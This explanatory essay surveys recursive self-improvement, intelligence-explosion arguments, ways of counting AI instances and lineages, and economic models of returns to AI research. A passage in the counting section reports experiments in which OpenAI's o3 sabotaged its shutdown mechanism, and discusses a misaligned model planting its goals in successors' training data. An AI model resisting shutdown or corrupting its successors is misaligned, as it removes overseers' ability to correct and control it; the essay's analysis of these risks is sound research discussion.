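# Recursive self-improvement, superintelligence, and how the number of AI instances affects risk

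## What is recursive self-improvement, and what counts as one AI?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and large companies are now working toward it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Its rival Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its research its model, Claude, carries out.

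Recursive self-improvement raises the question of whether AI could improve itself far beyond human ability, and what it would need to do so. Another question is whether running more AIs increases the risk. Companies run many copies of their models at once, and people sometimes argue that each additional human-level AI is another chance of disaster. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as "one AI", which is not obvious.

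### How developers make and run a model

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. A large network has many billions of weights, and a training algorithm sets them. The algorithm feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Strictly speaking, a model is the set of weights that training produces.

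The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a text by working through billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model. Some of this training has the model imitate smaller, better sets of examples. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can often check the answer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, notes that the stages after pretraining have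 begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

Running the finished model is called inference. In today's systems the weights normally stay fixed during inference, so the model does not learn anything lasting from a conversation alone. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which improves the answers but uses more computing power per question. Developers also add software, called scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser and a way to run code. A model with scaffolding that works through a task over many steps is called an agent. Products usually bundle several of these parts. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

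All of this takes computing power, or "compute". Developers use it to train models, run experiments, and run trained models, which is called inference. The same chips can often do any of these jobs, so a company that runs more agents has fewer chips left to train its next model.

### Where AI can improve AI

A feedback loop exists when what a system produces today becomes an input to the system tomorrow. AI development has several places where one can form:

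- Chips. AI tools help engineers design hardware, and better hardware makes the next model cheaper to train and run. This loop is slow, since somebody has to manufacture the chip.
- Training methods. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives two early examples: researchers used AI in 2016 to find better algorithms for adjusting weights, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the operation that fills most of a neural network's running time.
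- Data. Models write text, code and worked solutions on which later models train. DeepMind's AlphaZero got to superhuman chess, shogi and Go in roughly this way, by learning from games it had played against itself. Its design stayed the same throughout, and its progress eventually levelled off.
- Weights. A model can generate many attempts at a problem, keep those that reach the right answer, and undergo further training on them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that this works for code and mathematics and degrades where nobody can check the answers. When a model grades its own work, training tends to exploit flaws in the grading.
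- The software around the model. Agents can rewrite their own scaffolding: their instructions, tools, memory and procedures. This needs no retraining at all.

Genewein and colleagues add that groups of agents can improve through how they are organised. If specialisation frees up resources, the group can use them for more agents and finer specialisation. But they point out that present-day groups gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial.

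A system can get better along any of these routes without getting better at improving AI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. A model that criticises and revises its own essay has improved the essay, but is no better at writing the next one. An agent that keeps a useful new tool has made a lasting gain, but the procedure that found the tool may not have improved. Self-improvement is recursive only if some of the gain reaches the improver, meaning whatever proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. The improver can consist of many parts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes RSI running through a combination of agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, with no single program editing itself.

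### Self-improvement, explosion and superintelligence

People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for different things, so they can agree on what a laboratory is doing and still disagree about whether RSI has begun there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, which it says has not happened yet. Ord uses it whether humans do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether progress explodes, merely speeds up, or soon fizzles out. By this definition, RSI has been under way for years, because programmers already use older models to write code for newer ones.

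The broad sense is more useful here because it lets us measure how much of the work humans still do and how strong the loop is. A definition that requires full autonomy makes it easy to overlook a strong loop that still has people in it.

An intelligence explosion is a narrower concept than RSI. It is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by RSI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It is called a software intelligence explosion if it comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays fixed. Economists sometimes use the term in a stricter mathematical sense, in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; the equations describe a period of very fast growth, which something would stop before capabilities became infinite.

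Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task, however it reaches that level. A program that beats every human at Go is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Superintelligence is usually compared with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

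RSI can occur without self-sustaining acceleration, and one estimate from September 2026 suggests that this is the current situation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether progress would keep speeding up if outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute, stopped growing. In their model, it would do so only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at around 9%, based on engineers' reports of their own speed-up. On these numbers, the feedback loop exists but is too weak to sustain the acceleration alone. They call the calculation rough and think the figure has been rising, so the result may not hold for long.

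AI progress can also accelerate without superintelligence. The testing organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model runs. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. Horizons used to double every seven months and then began to double about every four, though the trend alone doesn't show how much of this acceleration came from AI helping with research and how much from bigger budgets. Anthropic also reported that its models remained far behind skilled people in judging which goals are worth pursuing, so progress had sped up well before any model exceeded people across the board.

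Cunningham and colleagues also describe the possibility that AI will become very good at the narrow skills that raise scores in AI research while improving much more slowly at everything else. Progress in the laboratory could then speed up with much less effect outside it.

### Model, instance, lineage, developer

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A man lets Claude fix his slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT model, a cluster of small Qwen models and the household's Alexa. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because one of these AIs routed his traffic through a defence contractor's network. It is unclear how many AIs were involved. Even the Claude agent and its copies could count as one AI or eighteen.

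Four units help distinguish the answers to what counts as one AI. A model is a trained set of weights. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context (the instructions, documents and conversation it is working from). A lineage is a series of successive models from one family. A developer is the organisation that trains the models. Suppose a developer has released four versions of its model and retired the oldest two. The newest version is now handling 800,000 conversations and the one before it 200,000.

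| What one counts | Number of AIs running | What its members share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 1 | Owners, staff, safety rules |
| Lineages | 1 | Ancestry: methods, data and code handed down |
| Models | 2 | Identical weights |
| Instances | 1,000,000 | Nothing beyond what the rows above supply |

The same situation can therefore be counted as one AI, two, or a million. If all the traffic moved to the newest version, one model would be running as a million instances. People have no equivalent to this. Genewein and colleagues stress that software can be copied without loss, including the contents of its memory, so a developer can duplicate an experienced agent halfway through a project and let the copies diverge.

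It is not always clear what counts as one AI. A single conversation can move between chips in different data centres, so counting machines would not work. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes counting the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware, but this is harder to apply when a product switches models mid-conversation, as some do. *The Pando Problem* points out that one set of weights can produce several distinct characters, depending on instructions and further training. A large group of instances working closely together may also behave so much like a single agent that Genewein and colleagues would count millions of them as one superintelligence.

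The right way to count AIs depends on the purpose. Arbel and colleagues argue that legal blame should follow goals, because if several instances pursue the same goals, penalising one deters nothing unless the penalty also reaches the others. They focus on goals because of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Training rewards behaviour, so it also instils whatever goals produce that behaviour, including some that nobody wanted. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs.

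In the same experiments, some models resisted more often when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models treat the survival of a copy as their own survival. This is weak evidence, because a change of wording can shift a model's behaviour for many reasons. But what counts as a model's survival still matters in practice. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly to give them less reason to avoid shutdown. If the thing with the goals is a single instance and its memories, storing the weights does not preserve it.

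Lineages matter for a different reason. Once models help build their successors, a misaligned model might plant its own goals in the code or data that shapes the next one. Ord lists this among the dangers of RSI, noting that a single unaligned AI could corrupt every system that came after it. We would overlook this danger if we counted only the instances running today.

### How self-improvement changes the number of AIs

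Self-improvement alters both how capable each instance is and how many instances can run, and both bear on risk. A simple equation that Ord takes from recent economic models shows the connection:

L = C × A

Here L is the total amount of AI labour, C is the compute available to run it, and A is how efficiently the software turns compute into work. If AI research doubles A, the same chips can run twice as many instances of the same ability. This can happen overnight, and the larger workforce can immediately do more research on algorithms. The developer can also use some or all of the gain to run fewer, more capable instances. A more capable instance could do more harm if it were misaligned. Running more instances creates more chances for something to go wrong and allows more of them to work together, though a million instances with identical weights may also share the same faults.

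## How does the argument for an intelligence explosion go, and is it valid?

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument in three sentences. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
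4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 has a small gap. By definition, the machine can design better machines than people can, but it doesn't follow that it can design one better than itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) closes the gap by adding the premise that people built the first such machine. The best machine people can design is then at least as good as this one, so if it can design a better machine than people can, it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

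An endless series of improvements is still not an explosion. To get from step 3 to step 4, one has to assume some things that Good left unstated:

- Each new machine is better at designing machines, and not only at other things.
- The gains do not shrink too quickly from one machine to the next.
- Nothing else that the work needs, such as chips, electricity or time for experiments, runs short.

Good also started from a machine already more intelligent than any human. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considered this far more than the argument needs, since natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to write computer science papers. He guessed that the intelligence explosion would start at a level somewhere below that of a fast copy of the mathematician John von Neumann that could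 pursue many lines of research at once.

Later versions of the argument therefore tend to begin at about human level. This makes the starting point easier to reach, but it weakens step 3, because a machine defined as equal to its designers is not guaranteed to outdo them. The first gain has to come from something else. In recent economic models, it comes from a developer running many copies of a human-level researcher, and more copies each time the software becomes more efficient. Chalmers instead attributes it to the method that produced the machine.

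### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Leaving aside one qualification for the moment, his premises are:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
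3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he commits himself to much less than Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. He supports premise 1 by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

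Premise 2 requires an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into software neuron by neuron isn't extendible either, because making the copy more exact wouldn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. The training methods behind today's models have been extendible so far, which supports the premise but doesn't prove that they will keep working at every level.

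The explosion comes from premise 3, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and gives an example of how it could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that case with two others, each for a series of machines that starts at 1 on some scale of intelligence.

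| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 50 generations | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | No limit |
| 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% …) | 1.33 | 1.56 | No limit, but reaching 100 takes over 10¹⁹ generations |
| Half the previous gain (10%, 5%, 2.5% …) | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never passes 1.22 |

In every row, each machine designs a better one, forever, but only the top row looks like an explosion. Good's conclusion therefore does not follow from his premises, and his "unquestionably" is too strong. Chalmers's argument is valid because the proportionality thesis rules out the lower rows. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, because at 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase takes only 49 generations.

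One difficulty is that whether an increase in intelligence counts as "proportionate" depends on the scale. Chalmers admits that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as the logarithm. He replies that we should use scales that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence, but that sense is rather vague for an argument that relies on it so heavily. He also shows how to do without a general notion of intelligence, by picking an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and asking which other abilities rise with it. An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if scientific or social judgement did not improve too.

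Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops systems from using the abilities they have, such as a war, a law, or a lack of interest in building successors. Chalmers thought that lack of interest and deliberate prevention were the most likely obstacles. He also counted resource shortages as defeaters, though he conceded that the line is blurry. So if chips ran out and progress stalled, his argument would still be valid even though no explosion would happen.

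Speed might make up for some of the shrinkage. In a 1996 version of the argument, Yudkowsky imagined human-level AIs that double computing speed after two years of work. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling long before that. But Chalmers points out that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

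### How much each improvement returns

By 2013 Yudkowsky had dropped the neat doubling and treated the question as one about investment. He asked how much better an AI becomes at improving itself when it spends its effort on getting better at thinking.

He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, though he warns that he isn't arguing by analogy. In a pile of uranium, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, a number called k, and dies away if k is below 1. In the first self-sustaining reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore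 depends on both the return on each round and the length of the round.

Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI by the value of k they imply:

- Below 1, there is a "fizzle". Each further improvement costs exponentially more work, so the gains soon become negligible.
- Slightly above 1, AI joins a world economy that has long grown roughly exponentially, and gradually raises its growth rate.
- Far above 1, there is an explosion. The AI rewrites its own software or rents more hardware, and can reinvest the gains without waiting for new chip factories.

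The historical evidence Yudkowsky collects is mixed. Exponentially more computing power has given chess programs only steady gains in Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength. But better software allowed Deep Rybka 3 to score about 500 points higher than IBM's Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

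Yudkowsky's own case for a large k rests mainly on human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains does not seem to have become drastically harder. Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure, so an AI that used each gain to speed up its next improvement should progress faster and faster on a problem of the same difficulty. This evidence is thin because it concerns one lineage, whose intelligence nobody can measure well, and Yudkowsky accepts that the difficulty almost certainly grows at a different rate for engineers than it did for evolution. He can fairly claim only that there is no known reason for the problem to become suddenly harder just above the human level.

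The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, states it as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI does the design work itself, so optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals that may be long. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, growth is hyperbolic and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite time.

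In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance, meaning how hard the system is to improve, falls over time. The example assumes that outside effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the system's own effort starts equal to that outside effort and then grows with its intelligence. Under these assumptions, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom thought a takeoff, meaning the rise from human level to superintelligence, would probably take between minutes and a few years.

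### Do the returns shrink too fast?

Bostrom inferred falling recalcitrance from Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. He supposed that machines had been doubling in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort. David Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Recalcitrance was therefore rising, which undermines the explosion on Bostrom's own formula.

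Thorstad thinks research normally gets harder as a field advances. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and the remaining ones are harder for anyone to find, so AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty.

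But rising difficulty has to be weighed against how much the technology improves. Doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, while research effort grew eighteenfold. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Intel, whose chips improved faster than its spending on them grew. If the research workforce had grown anywhere near as fast as transistor counts, it would have had far more effort than the harder ideas required. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI research, where the product can do the research, and argues that the feedback could outweigh the diminishing returns.

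Thorstad replies that intelligence does not increase at the same rate as hardware improves. If it did, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and few people would accept that. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, also argues against Good from chess, where Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially.

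The chess example is weaker than it looks because of how Elo ratings work. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. The same games can support either side of the argument depending on the scale, which is an example of Chalmers's rescaling problem.

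Thorstad asks his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, which has doubled every few months, is a candidate but not a conclusive one, because spending on AI also grew exponentially over those years and the length of a task is not obviously a measure of intelligence. It is more promising to measure AI labour instead, since we can count instances without agreeing on what intelligence is. The question then becomes how much faster research goes with twice as many researchers, which we can at least study.

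Thorstad has a stronger objection, which is that Chalmers barely supports the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's main example is Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than the average person's, yet it led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but still could not have designed what he did.

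Thorstad adds that fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Current projections show it levelling off at around 11 billion. This is a reasonable caution, but it counts most against the claim Thorstad is disputing, that growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. Compressing a few years of AI progress into a few months would take much less growth than reaching AI++, and most of his objections don't rule it out.

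### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a clever child who grew up in the jungle would never learn to read. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems.

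Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over every conceivable world, including worlds where the past gives no clue about the future. In the real world patterns persist, so some methods work across a far wider range of problems than others, which is why humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. He also argues that a mind needs some experience, but not necessarily a lot. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself.

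Go is a convenient example for Yudkowsky, though, because the rules are complete, a computer can play millions of games, and each game has a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine does not need human culture when it can easily simulate its surroundings. It is weaker evidence about work that has to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

Chollet's more damaging point is that civilisation builds AI, using its books, computers and accumulated science, and that no individual could do it alone. This affects step 3 of Good's argument, because Good's machine outdoes any individual person, but its builders might be thousands of people working together. A machine could be cleverer than each of them and still be worse at designing AI than all of them combined.

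Yudkowsky replies that humans combine their abilities badly in groups. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people in a chess game, even though they coordinated online under four chess masters. AIs can also work in large numbers, and can share information faster than people can talk. So Chollet's point means that AI would have to match a research community, not just a good researcher, to start the loop, but it doesn't show that AI could never do so.

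Chollet also claimed that science already improves itself, since better tools help make better tools, yet it advances at a steady pace despite growing effort. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he had already reported roughly linear progress in his own field and every other field he knew. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science and blamed bureaucracy for the steady pace, but pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially in spite of every bottleneck.

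We can't learn much from either record about what happens when the researchers themselves improve, because human brains stayed the same throughout. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, partly agrees with Chollet but thinks that simulating more people of average ability, and running them faster, would speed up discovery. Yudkowsky guesses that if researchers thought a thousand times faster, AI progress might go only fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Even a fiftyfold speedup would be a large effect. But if steady progress requires exponentially growing effort, AI labour would have to keep multiplying just to maintain the present pace.

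### What is the "self" that improves?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the word "self" refers to in "recursive self-improvement". He accepts that models have become much better at programming and mathematics, and attributes this to training on tasks whose answers a program can check. He doubts that the other skills a researcher needs have improved with them. In one experiment he describes, AI agents working on research questions from unpublished papers managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio also worries that instances with the same training will keep converging on the same ideas.

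One possible reply is that the argument never needed a single self. Yudkowsky told Chollet that it hardly matters whether we picture one agent or a hundred, as long as together they behave like something that pursues a goal, and Ord's broad definition of RSI does not require a single self either. But if the improver is the whole loop of agents, tests and people, the returns have to be sustained across the whole loop. If choosing good questions remains a human job, progress is limited by how fast humans can do it, however good the programming becomes. Chalmers had allowed for a version of this problem when he warned that a self-amplifying ability might not improve other abilities. Salvaggio's evidence comes from particular models in mid-2026, so the strength of his objection depends on how quickly models' research judgement improves.

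In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply an idea of von Neumann's from the 1940s to AI that modifies itself without help. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, and the process can become explosive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, to cross this threshold, an AI needs an adequate internal description of the system it is changing. They find no evidence that current language models have one, and they find that today's self-improvement methods tend to level off after a few rounds and depend on outside tests. However, the need for such a description is a hypothesis about fully autonomous self-modification. A model that designs and trains a successor, and checks it against outside tests, might manage without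 one, and Good's argument requires only a successor.

### Which premises are matters of fact?

Some parts of the argument are true because of what the words mean, so no experiment could refute them, but they don't establish what will happen. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that outdoes all its builders at such activities, both individually and as a group, can design a machine better than itself. If each generation improves on the last by at least some fixed percentage, the machines will eventually pass any given level of ability.

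The remaining premises are empirical. Today's training methods might not extend far past human ability, skill at AI research might not rise along with skill at programming, and people might decide not to build the next system. Intelligence could also have a ceiling, though one far above the human level would still leave room for an explosion. Most importantly, each improvement has to add enough research ability to produce the next one, which will probably be harder to find.

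Good's argument is invalid as he wrote it, because it includes no premise about the size of the returns to research. Adding one makes the argument valid, but whether that premise is true depends on a quantity that nobody can work out by reasoning alone. In the simplest growth models, that quantity is r, the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Researchers can estimate r from the history of software.

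## How large must the returns to AI research be for progress to accelerate?

The standard model of the feedback loop starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of work that AI gets out of a given amount of compute. dA/dt is how fast A is rising, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta).

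λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, and they have already corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Nobody can make those gains a second time. If β is 0.4, then every time A doubles, its percentage growth rate falls by about a quarter unless more researchers join.

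With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow permanently. Yet technology has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. Ord recounts Jones's explanation that better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the growing population kept progress going.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Research labour is then L = C × A, compute multiplied by software efficiency. Hold C fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion, and put C × A in place of L:

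dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on the right is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. The condition for acceleration is therefore λ > β, or in terms of the returns to research:

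r = λ/β > 1

If r is 1.5, doubling the cumulative research input makes the software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient, so the same chips can do 2.8 times as much research. The next doubling requires only twice as much research as the last, so it takes less time. If r is 0.67, doubling the input makes the software only about 1.6 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes longer.

The table compares these two values with the borderline case. In each row, the first doubling of A takes a year.

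| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Growth rate after ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 4 times the starting rate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The same | 10 years | Unchanged |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.15 times | 20 years | A quarter of the starting rate |

In the top row, the doubling times shorten so quickly that A would in theory become infinite after 7.7 years. In the bottom row, progress slows but never stops, and software still becomes a thousand times more efficient within about two decades. Whether r is just above or just below 1 would make little difference for the first few doublings.

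r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. If λ were 1.5 and β were 1, r would be 1.5 again, yet each doubling would take 0.71 times as long as the last, compared with 0.87 in the table. So a forecast of how fast an explosion would go needs both exponents, and they are harder to measure than their ratio.

r also leaves out what happens at the moment of automation. If a developer with a few thousand researchers could suddenly run the equivalent of millions, progress would jump whatever r was. The value of r would then decide whether the new pace kept rising or gradually fell back.

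The letter r means different things in different papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, while in what follows it always means the ratio λ/β. The two are easy to mix up because both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, but their values usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, Ord's exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

### Estimates from the history of software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research that went into it. If efficiency grew by 30% a year while research effort grew by 20% a year, r would be about 1.5. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in Forethought's 2025 report on software intelligence explosions and got values from 1 to 4 across several kinds of software.

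Chess shows how misleading this shortcut can be. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually detailed records. They converted each gain in Elo points into the amount by which computing power could be cut while keeping the program as strong as it was before the gain. About 99 Elo points equal one doubling of efficiency on this scale, so steady Elo gains count as exponential growth. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the developers' shared testing platform.

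Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole Jones equation to 255 data points, they found a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83. Dividing the growth rates works well when both quantities have been growing exponentially for long enough to settle into a steady relationship. Otherwise it can overstate the effect of research growth. Stockfish's developers would have kept improving the program even if they had run the same number of tests every day, but this method attributes those improvements to the growth in testing.

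An r of 0.83 means progress would slow gradually. With these exponents, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last. The uncertainty is large enough that the true value of r could be slightly above 1.

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure per field, the average rate of progress. Efficiency had doubled every nine months in computer vision, for example, and about every six years in linear programming, a standard method for finding the best way to allocate resources. They measured research effort by counting the people publishing papers in each field. Because they had so little data, they started from a deliberately vague guess about r, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, and calculated how much each field's figure should narrow it.

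Anson Ho later returned to the question with Parker Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the same method, with the number of published papers as the measure of research effort, and added language models. Tadepalli instead divided the growth in AI efficiency by the growth in staff at leading AI companies. His efficiency figure relies mainly on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed score on a set of science questions has fallen. He also lists an estimate for computer vision by Davidson and Houlden.

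| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, which solve logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
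| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Nearly all the central estimates of r are above 1, which is some evidence that research on AI software could sustain an acceleration. They are much higher than the estimate for the American economy as a whole, which is about 0.27 because productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%.

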